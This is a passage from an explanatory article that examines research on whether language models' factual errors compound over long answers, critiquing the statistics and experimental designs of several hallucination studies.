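A minimum segment size, m, can exclude splits that leave too few claims on one side. A biography whose supported claims all come before its unsupported ones scores 1. Spataru and colleagues expected a biography without a clear separation between the two to score around 0.5.

In one study, each model wrote 500 biographies, and the researchers labelled the claims with a version of FActScore. Average scores ranged from 0.763 for the smallest LLaMA 2 model to 0.795 for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 at 0.781. The researchers concluded that models tend to write correct facts first and then "drift away".

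These averages look high compared with 0.5, but 0.5 is the wrong comparison, because the score always uses the most favourable split. Take four claims that are alternately right and wrong. If one claim per side is enough, splitting after the first gives

½ × (1/1 + 2/3) ≈ 0.83

which is higher than the average of any model in the study. Requiring two claims on each side leaves only the split in the middle, and the score falls to 0.5.

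Longer biographies have the same problem. The main LLaMA 2 sample averaged 47 claims per biography. At the model's overall precision, about 21 of them would be supported. If the first claim is supported, splitting after it gives ½ × (1 + 26/46) ≈ 0.78. If the last is unsupported, splitting before it gives ½ × (21/46 + 1) ≈ 0.73. If the 47 claims are in random order, at least one of these conditions holds about three-quarters of the time. An average of 0.78 could therefore reflect little more than a correct opening claim, such as the person's nationality.

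Spataru and colleagues tested how much the minimum number of claims on each side matters by trying values from 0 to 5. With a minimum of three, 44.89% of the biographies still scored above 0.75. This is much better evidence, because the same 47 claims in random order would score above 0.75 only about one time in ten.

The researchers also ran a permutation test on the biographies that scored at least 0.75, about 40% of the total. They shuffled the labels of each biography 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled version scored at least as high as the original. The average probability was below 0.02 according to the main text, but below 0.02%, a hundred times smaller, according to the appendix. Either way, chance would rarely produce such an order, and the researchers conclude that more than 40% of the biographies show statistically significant drift. The test almost certainly required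 more than one claim on each side of the split, because otherwise shuffled versions would have reached 0.78 almost half the time.

Even a significant result may partly reflect clustering rather than a decline in accuracy. Claims from the same sentence tend to be right or wrong together, and shuffling breaks up these clusters. Large clusters of errors make a high score more likely than in a shuffled text, even if the clusters are equally likely to come early or late. Scoring every biography backwards as well would be a simple control. If errors were clustered but not concentrated at the end, high scores would be about as common backwards as forwards.

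The position of the turning point is stronger evidence about the cause. In 37% of the biographies, it came within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% had ten correct claims before the first wrong one. So the model typically gets a few basic facts right and then makes many mistakes, rather than gradually deteriorating after a long accurate passage. A biography of the rugby player Steve Cummins, for example, begins with one correct fact and continues with a list of clubs he never played for.

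One of the printed examples resembles compounding. A biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand correctly says that she is a former flight attendant, then says in consecutive sentences that she is also a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. Each sentence copies the form of the one before, and the model seems to be stuck in a pattern that its own text created. This is an effect of the prefix but not of an earlier error, because the sentence that started the pattern was true.

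### What happens when the same model writes more?

Zhao and colleagues instead varied how much a model had to write. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words and checked the claims with BAFE. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

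These figures are averages over whole answers, so they don't directly show how accurate the later words are. If claims are spread evenly and the first 100 words of a 200-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, the second 100 words must have a precision of roughly 2 × 92.2 − 94.5 = 89.9% to bring the average down to the 92.2% measured at 200 words.

| Requested length | Precision of the biography | Implied precision of the added words |
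|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | |
| 200 words | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 89.4% |

On this estimate, the error rate nearly doubles after the first hundred words, from 5.5% to about 10%, and then hardly changes. If each error permanently raised the risk of further ones, the rate should keep rising as more biographies came to contain an error. Another of their experiments, which used ordinary GPT-4o biographies, also showed most of the decline in accuracy early on. 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence were supported, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in all sentences after the first.

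The early drop may show only that first sentences are unusually easy, since they usually give well-known facts such as nationality and profession.

### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations for the decline: error propagation, the growing length of the context, and running out of well-known facts, which they call "facts exhaustion".

In a test of the effect of context, GPT-4o wrote a biography in two sections, and only the second was scored. The second section was always 200 words about the person's career, while the first covered their early life or personal life and varied in length. Lengthening the first section had no noticeable effect on the precision of the second. When the section on early life grew from about 100 to 400 words, the precision of the career section went from 92.50% to 92.26%. With a section on personal life, it went from 92.49%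 to 92.79%.

This is also evidence against lasting compounding. A 400-word section will normally contain more errors than a 100-word one, so if those errors had made everything after them less reliable, the career section should have been less accurate. The result doesn't show whether errors spread within a section, where the sentences are more closely related.

To test facts exhaustion, the researchers kept each answer at about 400 words and varied the number of topics it covered. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote one answer about a person's early life and another about the person's career. In the other, it wrote two answers that each covered both topics, with about 200 words on each, and the second answer reversed their order. Both conditions produced about 400 words per topic in total, but an answer covering two topics needed only half as much material on each as an answer covering one.

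Covering two topics instead of one raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points across the three pairs of topics tested. The gain was smallest for early life and career (86.02% to 88.27%) and largest for early life and personal life (82.49% to 85.35%). Context length can't explain the gains, because the answers were equally long. In other tests, the researchers found only a weak link between neighbouring errors and no lasting harm from a false first sentence. They conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the decline.

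The experiment supports this conclusion but doesn't fully rule out compounding. If an error about someone's childhood mainly affects later claims about that childhood, changing the topic after 200 words would protect the rest of the answer, and precision would rise even if the model had plenty of reliable facts left. The case against compounding therefore depends largely on the other tests.

One of the paper's examples is also hard to explain by the model running out of facts. In a 100-word answer, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. In a 200-word answer, it wrote that he was elevated to that post in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as an error. The model had not run out of facts about the appointment, since it gave a different date in the shorter answer. It seems to have retrieved or phrased the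 same fact differently in the longer one.

The differences are also small, between about one and four points, while BAFE disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of claims in its validation. BAFE's mistakes would mostly cancel out if they were equally common in both conditions. But an evaluator may reject true claims more often when they are obscure, because fewer web pages confirm them. If longer answers contain more obscure claims, those answers would appear less accurate than they are.

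Topic can affect accuracy more than length does. The career sections were about 92% accurate, while answers covering early life and career together were 88.27% accurate. If both halves of these answers had similar numbers of claims, about 84% of the claims about early life were supported. Accuracy could therefore rise during a biography that moves from childhood to career, or fall during one that ends with the subject's private life, even if the model's reliability on each topic stayed the same.

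All these experiments used GPT-4o, and the tests of the three explanations used only biographies. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on the model following instructions about length, and that they could not observe what the model knew. "Exhaustion" is their interpretation of how the outputs changed.

### Declines that exhaustion doesn't explain

A model can't put its safest facts first when the prompt sets their order. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) had 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters answer five questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, with one long answer per topic. The models got 51.3% of the first requested facts right but only 30.1% of the fifth, losing about five percentage points at each position. The researchers suggest that keeping track of several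 requests puts a growing load on the model.

The prompt fixed the order here, but the earlier questions may have been easier. An OpenAI model wrote the questions from the text of each Wikipedia article, and articles generally begin with the best-known facts. When the models answered each question separately, most got between 30% and 50% right. The first fact in the long answer was correct more often than that, which suggests that the first questions were easier. Comparing accuracy at each position in the two formats, or shuffling the questions, would show how much of the decline remains after accounting for question difficulty.

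Amit and colleagues used tasks that don't require stored facts, such as multiplying matrices and translating a DNA sequence letter by letter. Each answer has exactly one correct form. More than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, were more accurate near the beginning of their answers than later. Running out of reliable knowledge can't explain this decline, because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

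Some of this decline may come from the scoring, which compares each part of the answer with the part in the same position in the correct solution, so one omission can make nearly all later parts count as wrong. For example, the sequence ACGTAC should become TGCATG. If a model leaves out the second letter and writes TCATG, only the first letter matches, even though the model translated all the others correctly. The researchers also tried a more flexible alignment, which changed the results for some tasks, but they consider the strict comparison more realistic.

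In the DNA task, they also estimated how much of the decline comes from length alone by comparing answers whose earlier parts were equally accurate. Accuracy still fell by an average of 0.43 as the answer grew, compared with 0.50 without this adjustment. About 67 letters into the answer, 95% of the decline had already occurred.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the stable precision Zhao and colleagues found with longer contexts. Copying a sequence requires a model to keep its exact place, while writing about someone's career does not. Their shortest first section was also about 100 words long, so they could have missed an effect that levels off this early.

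## Is an error more likely after an earlier error?

Accuracy can decline over an answer for many reasons, so a more direct test of compounding compares claims that follow an error with claims that follow a correct claim. Such studies have generally found that errors are more common after errors, in one case four times as common. But much of that difference can arise without any error influencing another, because some answers are inaccurate throughout.

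### Conditional error rates, relative risk and autocorrelation

Let U stand for an unsupported claim and S for a supported one. Two conditional error rates describe what comes directly after each:

P(U | U) = unsupported claims directly after a U / all claims directly after a U

P(U | S) = unsupported claims directly after an S / all claims directly after an S

The relative risk is P(U | U) / P(U | S). It equals 1 if errors are equally common in both places.

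In the Torvald biography, labelled 0 1 | 0 0 | 1 | 0 1 | 0 0, all three claims that directly follow an error are correct, and three of the five that directly follow a correct claim are wrong, so the relative risk is zero. But if "after an error" means anywhere after one, two of the seven claims that qualify are wrong. Studies use both definitions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Autocorrelation measures how closely a series resembles a shifted copy of itself. Let xₜ be 1 if claim t is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let x̄ be the share of wrong claims in the answer. The autocorrelation at lag k, that is, between claims k places apart, is

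rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

The numerator sums over all pairs of claims k places apart, and the denominator sums over all claims. In the Torvald biography, no error directly follows another, so r₁ is −0.56.

In a long series with a steady error rate p, r₁ is very nearly P(U | U) − P(U | S). The covariance of neighbouring claims is p × P(U | U) − p². Since p = p × P(U | U) + (1 − p) × P(U | S), this covariance equals p(1 − p) × [P(U | U) − P(U | S)]. Dividing it by the variance, p(1 − p), gives the difference between the two rates, whereas relative risk is their ratio. In the earlier example, with a 15% risk directly after an error and 5% otherwise, the autocorrelation is only 0.10 but the relative risk is 3.

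### The ANAH dataset

Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) reported the fourfold difference in *ANAH*. They collected about 4,300 answers in English and Chinese to questions about people, places, events and things, and labelled every sentence, about 12,000 in total. GPT-4 first compared each sentence with a reference document, and human annotators then checked and corrected its labels. GPT-4's labels matched the human ones 87% of the time.

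Each sentence received one of four labels: no hallucination, contradictory (it conflicts with the reference), unverifiable (the reference doesn't cover it) or no fact. One answer about the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam contains all four. It opens correctly, gets the title of one of his books wrong, then credits him with helping to develop the decimal system, which the reference doesn't mention. It ends with "I hope my reply is helpful", which states no fact.

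Ji and colleagues compared sentences that had a hallucination anywhere before them in the answer with sentences that had none.

| Language | Hallucinated, after an earlier hallucination | Hallucinated, otherwise | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.51% | 14.61% | 4.0 |
| Chinese | 52.54% | 17.2% | 3.1 |

They write that this "quantitatively confirms the accumulation effect of hallucinations". The Khayyam answer counts towards the higher rate because the error about the decimal system comes after the wrong title, but it is hard to see how the title could have led to that error.

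### Two kinds of answer in one average

The dataset contains two answers to each question, and they differ enormously in quality. GPT-3.5 wrote one with the reference document in front of it. An early version of InternLM-7B, a much smaller model, wrote the other without it. In English, 8.8% of the sentences written with a reference were hallucinated, compared with 57.0% of those written without one. (A sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the table beside it is clear.)

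Suppose that half the answers are of each kind and that errors within each kind are completely independent. Consider the third sentence of an answer. The chance that at least one of the first two is wrong is 1 − 0.912² = 0.169 with a reference and 1 − 0.430² = 0.815 without. The third sentence is then wrong with probability

(0.169 × 0.088 + 0.815 × 0.570) / (0.169 + 0.815) = 48.7%

if there is an earlier error, and

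(0.831 × 0.088 + 0.185 × 0.570) / (0.831 + 0.185) = 17.6%

if there isn't. That is a relative risk of 2.8 without any compounding. An earlier error matters here only as a clue: 83% of the answers that contain one were written without a reference.

The published English gap is 44 percentage points, compared with 31 in this calculation, though the comparison is rough because the published rates cover every position and not just the third sentence. Compounding might account for the remaining 13 points, but so might differences in difficulty among the answers written without a reference. If half of those answers had 25% of their sentences wrong and the other half had 89%, the average would still be 57%. Independent errors would then produce rates of 57.8% and 13.3%, a slightly wider gap than the published one. It is unclear whether the answers varied that much. ChatGPT's accuracy in biographies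 varied about that much with the rarity of the subject, but Ji and colleagues favoured topics that people often write about, which should narrow the range.

The two-group calculation explains less of the Chinese result. In Chinese, 24.1% of sentences were hallucinated with a reference and 63.9% without. From these rates, the calculation gives a 50.9% chance that the third sentence is hallucinated if either of the first two was, and 31.4% if neither was. The first figure is close to the published one, but the second is nearly twice the published 17.2%. Something else must separate good answers from bad ones in Chinese, whether compounding or difficulty.

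Calculating the rates separately for each kind of answer would remove the largest part of the problem. A later dataset, *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), allows much finer divisions. It adds answers from 13 more models, each writing with and without a reference, for a total of about 197,000 answers and 822,000 sentences. However, a trained model labelled most of them, and its final version agreed with the human labels on 89.55% of a test set.

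### Sentences after factual and non-factual text

Guan and colleagues made a similar comparison with their five-sentence paragraphs.

| Text before the sentence | Factual | Contradicted by Wikipedia | No evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely factual | 45.0% | 45.5% | 9.5% |
| At least one non-factual sentence | 15.1% | 42.1% | 42.7% |

Counting both sentences that Wikipedia contradicts and sentences for which the annotators found no evidence, 84.9% of sentences are non-factual after a non-factual one and 55.0% otherwise, a relative risk of 1.5. The relative risk could not have exceeded about 1.8, since 1.8 times 55% is 99%. Contradicted sentences are slightly less common after an error, so the whole increase comes from sentences without evidence. These would naturally cluster in paragraphs about subjects that Wikipedia covers only briefly.

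Sentence position also confounds the comparison. The 45.0% is 104 factual sentences out of 231, and Guan and colleagues include sentences with no preceding text in that 231. Their annotation counts 137 opening sentences, so these make up more than half of the "entirely factual" row. The table therefore largely compares first sentences with later ones, and sentences without evidence become more common later in the paragraph anyway.

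Guan and colleagues also combined results from four models, whose share of factual sentences ranged from 10.2% to 37.4%. Combining them explains little of the 30-point gap in the table. If errors were independent within each model and the models contributed equally, the second sentence would be non-factual 74.0% of the time after a non-factual first sentence and 68.5% after a factual one, a gap of about 5.5 points. Guan and colleagues draw no firm conclusion and say it may be difficult to "affirm the causality".

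Amit and colleagues also found this association in their tasks, which need no judge, so it doesn't depend on doubtful labels. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. The pattern was similar with and without step-by-step prompting, and for ordinary and reasoning models. But the averages combine strong models with weak ones and easy problems with hard ones, so an early mistake may again be mainly a sign of a weak model or a hard problem.

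### Does the gap fade with distance?

Compounding that wears off quickly differs from the effect of a hard subject in how the correlation between errors changes with distance. If an error raises the risk only for the next claim, from 5% to 15%, the correlation is 0.1 between neighbouring claims, 0.01 between claims two apart and 0.001 between claims three apart. In the earlier example of easy and hard subjects, the correlation is 0.1 at every distance.

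*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) examines GPT-3 passages that people had labelled sentence by sentence. Hallucinations were more likely to follow a hallucinated sentence than a correct one, at several distances. The paper attributes this to snowballing and uses it to build a detector, which samples possible next sentences and treats hallucinations in them as evidence that the current sentence is also hallucinated. The detector can work even if errors cluster only because some passages are about hard subjects, since hallucinations in the sampled sentences would still be a sign that the subject is hard.

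If the error rate stays higher for several sentences after an error, the cause could be permanent compounding, but a mixture of easy and hard passages would produce the same pattern without any compounding.

### Comparing claims within the same answer

One remedy is to drop answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong. Chakrabarti did this for several sizes of the open model Qwen3, using Claude with web search to label the claims. For the version with 8 billion parameters, a claim was unsupported 65% of the time after an unsupported claim and 23% after a supported one, a relative risk of 2.85. In the mixed answers alone, the rates were 50% and 29%, and the relative risk fell to 1.71. It also fell at every other size tested, so differences between answers accounted for a good part of the original figure.

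It is hard to say how much of the remaining relative risk of 1.71 comes from compounding, because keeping only mixed answers biases the estimate in both directions. Mixed answers still differ in difficulty, which pushes the relative risk up. In the example of easy and hard subjects, where errors are independent and each answer has 20 sentences, keeping only the mixed answers lowers the relative risk from 3.2 to about 1.1, which is still above 1.

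Selecting mixed answers also pushes the relative risk down. With only two claims per answer, every mixed answer has exactly one error, so an error never follows another, however the model behaves. The distortion shrinks as answers get longer. With eight claims per answer and independent errors at a constant rate of 30%, the relative risk among mixed answers would be 0.92 instead of 1. A relative risk of 1.71 is well above that, so this selection can't have produced it.

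A more thorough remedy gives every answer its own baseline. In a separate analysis of how accuracy changes with position, Chakrabarti fitted a model with a "random intercept", a term that makes all the claims in one answer more or less likely to be right. For the same Qwen3 model on general-knowledge questions, the fitted intercepts had a standard deviation of 1.19 in log-odds. If a typical answer has 35% of its claims wrong, an answer one standard deviation harder has 64% wrong, and an answer one standard deviation easier has 14% wrong.

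Adding a term for the previous claim would turn this into a test of compounding:

log-odds of an error = answer's baseline + β × position + γ × (1 if the previous claim was wrong, otherwise 0)

A positive γ would mean that errors follow errors more often than the answer's general difficulty and the claim's position can explain. But the baseline has to be estimated from the same few claims being tested. If an answer has one error, that error raises the estimated baseline, so the correct claims around it look better than expected. This makes an error seem to lower the chance of another. Autocorrelation calculated around each answer's own average has the same fault. For independent errors at a constant rate, r₁ averages −1/N in an answer of N claims, which is a negligible −0.017 for 60 claims but −0.2 for five. ANAH's answers average fewer than three sentences, which is far too short for this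 method.

If difficulty changes during an answer, measuring the effect of an earlier error still requires an intervention. Amit and colleagues, for example, insert errors into answers and compare each edited answer with the unedited version for the same model, problem and position. But the experimenters choose the errors, and a model may respond differently to a random wrong item than to a plausible mistake of its own.

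### How weak is a correlation of 0.1?

Zhao and colleagues calculated the autocorrelation of errors in GPT-4o's biographies using each biography's own average, which removes the effect of some people being consistently harder to write about than others. The mean autocorrelation was about 0.1 at lag 1 and close to zero at every lag from 2 to 8. At lag 1, GPT-3.5 had about the same value and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.18. GPT-4o's descriptions of other subjects showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that error propagation is weak and short-lived.

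Whether 0.1 is weak depends on the scale. About 8% of the claims in GPT-4o's 200-word biographies were unsupported. With p = 0.08 and r₁ = 0.1, the two conditional rates are

P(U | U) = p + r₁(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 17.2%

P(U | S) = p(1 − r₁) = 0.08 × 0.9 = 7.2%

If the whole correlation is causal, an error makes the next claim 2.4 times as likely to be wrong as it would be after a correct claim. The same correlation would give a very different ratio at other error rates.

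| Overall error rate | After an error | After a correct claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 12.1 |
| 8% | 17.2% | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 1.2 |

"Weak" is a fair description of the correlation's effect on the total number of errors. At these rates, a biography of 60 claims has about 4.8 errors, compared with 4.3 if every claim had the 7.2% risk. So even if the correlation is entirely due to compounding, compounding adds only about half an error per biography.

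The conclusion that the effect is short-lived is less certain, because subtracting each answer's own average also hides most of a permanent effect. Suppose the first error in a 60-claim biography is the 20th claim, and every later claim has a 15% chance of being wrong. Most of the biography then has the same raised error rate, so subtracting the average removes most of the effect. The expected autocorrelation is only about 0.02 at short lags, which is hard to distinguish from zero on a graph. The stronger evidence against lasting compounding in GPT-4o is that a longer opening section did not make the career section less accurate.

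### Neighbours in the same sentence

The lag-1 correlation may come entirely from claims within the same sentence. Zhao and colleagues measure it between neighbouring claims, which often share a sentence. If each sentence contains four claims, three out of four neighbouring pairs lie within a sentence. A correlation of 0.13 within sentences and none between them would then give about 0.1 overall.

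Claims from the same sentence can be wrong together for trivial reasons, such as when two overlapping claims both contain the wrong year of Torvald's move. If such overlaps come mostly in pairs, they would be consistent with the near-zero correlations from lag 2 onwards. If all the claims in a sentence tended to be right or wrong together, the correlation should still be visible at lag 2, because half of the pairs of claims two places apart would come from the same sentence. Excluding all same-sentence pairs would show whether any correlation remains between claims in different sentences.

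A relative risk means little without the unit it refers to, and counting individual words is the extreme case. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the stretches of text that were hallucinated. A word was hallucinated with probability 0.902 if the previous word was, and 0.006 if it wasn't, a ratio of 150 to 1. This ratio has almost nothing to do with compounding, because the marked stretches average 9.4 tokens and most words inside one necessarily follow another hallucinated word.

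### What labelling mistakes do to the correlation

Random labelling mistakes hide real compounding. Suppose the true error rate is 8%, the true correlation is 0.1, and an evaluator independently gets each label wrong 10% of the time. It marks 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.1 = 16.4% of claims as wrong, and most of those are actually right. Each label still carries some information, but the covariance between neighbours shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64, while the variance of the labels grows. The measured correlation is

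0.64 × 0.1 × (0.08 × 0.92) / (0.164 × 0.836) ≈ 0.03

The relative risk would appear to be 1.2 instead of 2.4.

This is a realistic amount of noise, about the same as BAFE's in its validation. But it can't have taken exactly this form in GPT-4o's biographies, because an evaluator that wrongly rejected a tenth of the true claims would have reported an error rate well above 8%. An evaluator that missed 30% of the false claims and rejected 4% of the true ones would get only 6% of the labels wrong and report an error rate of 9.3%, but would still reduce a correlation of 0.1 to 0.04. The real correlation in those biographies could therefore be well above 0.1, as long as the mistakes were independent.

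Evaluator mistakes that come in groups raise the measured correlation. Suppose the real errors are independent, but the evaluator sometimes wrongly rejects two neighbouring claims together, perhaps because it has matched both to the wrong film. If a fifth of all rejected claims come from such pairs, the measured lag-1 correlation is 0.1 even though errors don't compound. With 60 claims per biography and an 8% rejection rate, this takes only one such pair in every two biographies. The lag-2 correlation would still be near zero, as Zhao and colleagues found.

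Labels made without a judge can also have this problem, as when Amit and colleagues compare items strictly by position. When they allowed for omitted items, precision rose in every task, most noticeably in one based on formal logic.

Annotators could find out which kind of mistake dominates in biographies with little work. They would need to recheck only the pairs of neighbouring claims that the evaluator rejected and a random sample of the claims it accepted. If many of the rejected pairs turned out to be true, the published correlation would be too high. If the rejections were correct but the accepted sample contained many scattered errors, the correlation would probably be too low.

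## What happens to later claims when an error is planted or corrected?

Researchers can test whether one error causes another by changing an answer partway through and letting the model continue from there. The two main experiments had conflicting results. Zhao and colleagues put a small error into the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies and found the rest about as accurate as before. Amit and colleagues put wrong letters into DNA sequences that models were translating, and the models became much less likely to get the next letter right. The experiments differ in tasks, models and the number of planted errors, which partly explains the conflict.

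### What an edit has to keep fixed

In the earlier example of easy and hard subjects, errors tend to follow errors although none causes another. If we replace a correct sentence in an answer about an easy subject with a false one, the next sentence still has a 1% chance of being wrong, because the subject is still easy. If the error rate did rise after such an edit, the edit must have caused the increase, because the difficulty of the subject hasn't changed.

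The effect on claim t is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(claim t is wrong | prompt, edited prefix) − P(claim t is wrong | prompt, original prefix)

Both terms use the same prompt and position, and in both the model writes claim t afresh. Suppose a model gets an item right 80% of the time, and researchers plant errors only in answers where it got that item right. If the planted errors have no effect, the model will still be right only 80% of the time on the second attempt, which looks like a fall from 100%. Regenerating the item from the unedited prefix also gives 80%, so the difference is correctly zero.

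Researchers also need to know whether the later claims are true, and in prose an edit can change which claims the model makes. If a biography with a planted error happens to leave out a difficult date, its precision goes up even though the model is no more reliable. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the same claim with and without the edit, but only if the task or prompt determines what comes next.

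### A false first sentence in GPT-4o's biographies

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, kept only the first sentence of each, and prompted a model to introduce a small factual error into it. GPT-4o then completed each biography twice, once from the original sentence and once from the altered one.

| Version | Precision of first sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
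|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Altered | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The second sentence became half a point less accurate, but the later text as a whole became slightly more accurate. The researchers conclude that errors don't propagate throughout the answer.

The planted errors were mild by design. The editing prompt suggested changing places, dates or minor career details, and ruled out any change to the main point. In the paper's example, Harrison Ford's birth date changes from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943. Little else in a biography depends on a birth date, which affects his age when he made a film but not which films he made. If a first sentence contains about five claims, a 14-point drop in its precision adds only about 0.7 false claims per biography, compared with about 5.6 already in the rest of an unaltered biography.

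The study doesn't report margins of error for these figures. If the test covered all 183 people in the dataset and a second sentence contains about four claims, the difference between the two versions has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. The half-point fall could therefore be chance, or the real fall could be two or three points. The figure for all later sentences is more precise because it is based on about 11,000 claims per version. If each planted error had permanently tripled the risk of further errors, later precision would have fallen by more than ten points, so the test rules out an effect that large for errors this mild.

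In another of the paper's examples, where more depends on the altered detail, the edit moved the radio host Mike Trivisonno from Cleveland to Cincinnati. GPT-4o's next sentence put his talk show in Cleveland, and the biography ended by calling him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. The model neither built on the error nor corrected it. This version also omitted his birth date, which GPT-4o had got wrong in the original. On average, the altered biographies had 58.6 later claims, compared with 60.4 in the originals, and omissions like this one may explain why their precision rose slightly.

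The false sentence may have been easier for GPT-4o to ignore because it was in the user's message. Separate instructions told GPT-4o to leave the sentence unchanged and to include only accurate information. These instructions were the same for both versions, so the comparison is fair, but GPT-4o was completing a text it had been given. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) points out that a model may recognize text in a prompt as coming from the user. That study instead plants sentences in the model's own reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written them.

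The result is more convincing because a known weakness of automatic evaluators would have increased the measured compounding. If BAFE had copied the planted details into later claims when rewriting them, those claims would have looked false.

### SALT

Amit and colleagues used a benchmark called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), whose tasks need no evaluator. A program generates each problem, so models can't have memorized the answers. The program then splits a model's final answer into units, such as the numbers in a matrix, and compares them with the solution position by position.

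| Task | What the model has to write | Problems | Units | Can a later unit depend logically on an earlier one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The partner of each letter (A–T, C–G) | 300 | 28,972 | No |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 | No |
| First-order logic | Truth values that follow from given formulas | 400 | 8,410 | Yes |
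| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 | No |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 | Usually not |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 | No |

The researchers ran these tasks on 55 models, 15 of them reasoning models. DNA answers average 97 letters, but a matrix product has only three numbers. The DNA task needs no knowledge of biology, yet the models averaged 37.8% on it, compared with 68.0% on code.

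When no errors were planted or corrected, answers with no errors so far usually stayed correct, while mostly wrong ones kept accumulating errors. This link was weaker in the code task and stronger for Kronecker products. Later units seldom depend logically on earlier ones in either task, so reasoning from false premises can't explain the difference.

Shifts in position could explain some of the link, because omitting one unit can make both earlier and later units count as wrong.

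### Corrupting and repairing a DNA sequence

In their intervention on the DNA task, Amit and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed some of the letters before a chosen position in a model's answer. They either corrupted this prefix by replacing correct letters with random wrong ones, or repaired it by replacing wrong letters with the right ones. The model then wrote the letter at the chosen position again, and they compared the result with a run from the unedited prefix for the same model, problem and position. They did this for 4,910 unedited prefixes and about 46,000 edited versions. Each edit swaps one letter for another, so later letters keep their positions.

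They looked separately at the share of correct letters in the whole prefix and in its last ten letters. Changing one of the last ten letters affects both shares, so they also estimated each share's effect while adjusting for the other. The table gives the average change in the chance that the next letter is right.

| Share of correct letters in | Adjusted for the other share? | After repair | After corruption | Overall slope |
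|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | No | +11.7 points | −23.1 points | 0.42 |
| Whole prefix | Yes | +8.3 points | −21.4 points | 0.37 |
| Last ten letters | No | +6.3 points | −23.8 points | 0.29 |
| Last ten letters | Yes | +2.5 points | −16.4 points | 0.19 |

A slope of 0.37 means that if the share of correct letters falls by 10 points, the chance of getting the next letter right falls by about 3.7 points.

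Amit and colleagues conclude that the whole prefix matters about twice as much as the last ten letters. This holds for equal changes in the share of correct letters in each, but not for single errors. In a 60-letter prefix, one more wrong letter lowers the overall share by 1/60, a loss of about 0.6 points. If the error is among the last ten letters, it also lowers the recent share by 1/10, a loss of another 1.9 points. A recent error is therefore about four times as harmful as a distant one. Distant errors matter more in total only because 50 of the 60 letters are distant.

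The researchers call the decline in accuracy with length a "bounded background degradation" because it levels off after about 67 letters. But after adjusting for errors in the prefix, the decline is 43 points, nearly twice the average loss from corruption. They describe it as an association because they didn't assign lengths at random. Their statistical model predicts that if everything before a letter is correct, the letter is right 92% of the time near the start but only 23% of the time at the longest lengths, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters. On this estimate, long answers go wrong even without earlier errors, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the correctness of the prefix is the main driver.

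The researchers chose the positions and the wrong letters at random, and they caution that a model's own errors could have different effects.

### An effect without logical dependence

The correct 50th letter of a DNA translation depends only on the 50th letter of the input. A wrong 20th letter can't change what the 50th should be, whereas a wrong city makes a later "She died there" false. The 50th letter also doesn't support the 20th. Of the three ways one error can lead to another, this leaves only the one in which errors in the earlier text make everything after it less reliable.

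That route could also explain why corruption does more harm than repair does good. In the earlier example, three quarters of authors are careful and get 1% of sentences wrong, while the rest get 17% wrong. Someone who has read ten sentences by an unknown author, and can tell which are false, should expect the following risk for the next sentence:

| Errors in the first ten sentences | Risk of error in the next |
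|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 16.3% |
| 3 | 17.0% |

Adding an error to a clean text raises the risk of a later error by nearly 8 points, while correcting one error out of three lowers it by less than 1. This difference could arise if the model judges its own prefix, so that a first error matters much more than the repair of one among several. A simpler explanation is that prefixes with many errors come mostly from models that are bad at the task, and correcting their earlier letters doesn't make them better at it.

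A general loss of reliability is only one possible explanation. To translate a sequence, a model has to keep track of where it is in the input, and it may do so partly by using the letters it has just written. A wrong letter could then make it lose track, even though the correct answer never depends on that letter. This would explain why recent errors are the most harmful, but it is less clear why much earlier errors should also matter.

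An experiment by Sinha and colleagues makes it easier for the model to keep track of where it is in the task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and checked only whether the model changed the total by the right amount. If the previous total was wrongly given as 50 and the new number is 7, 57 counts as correct.

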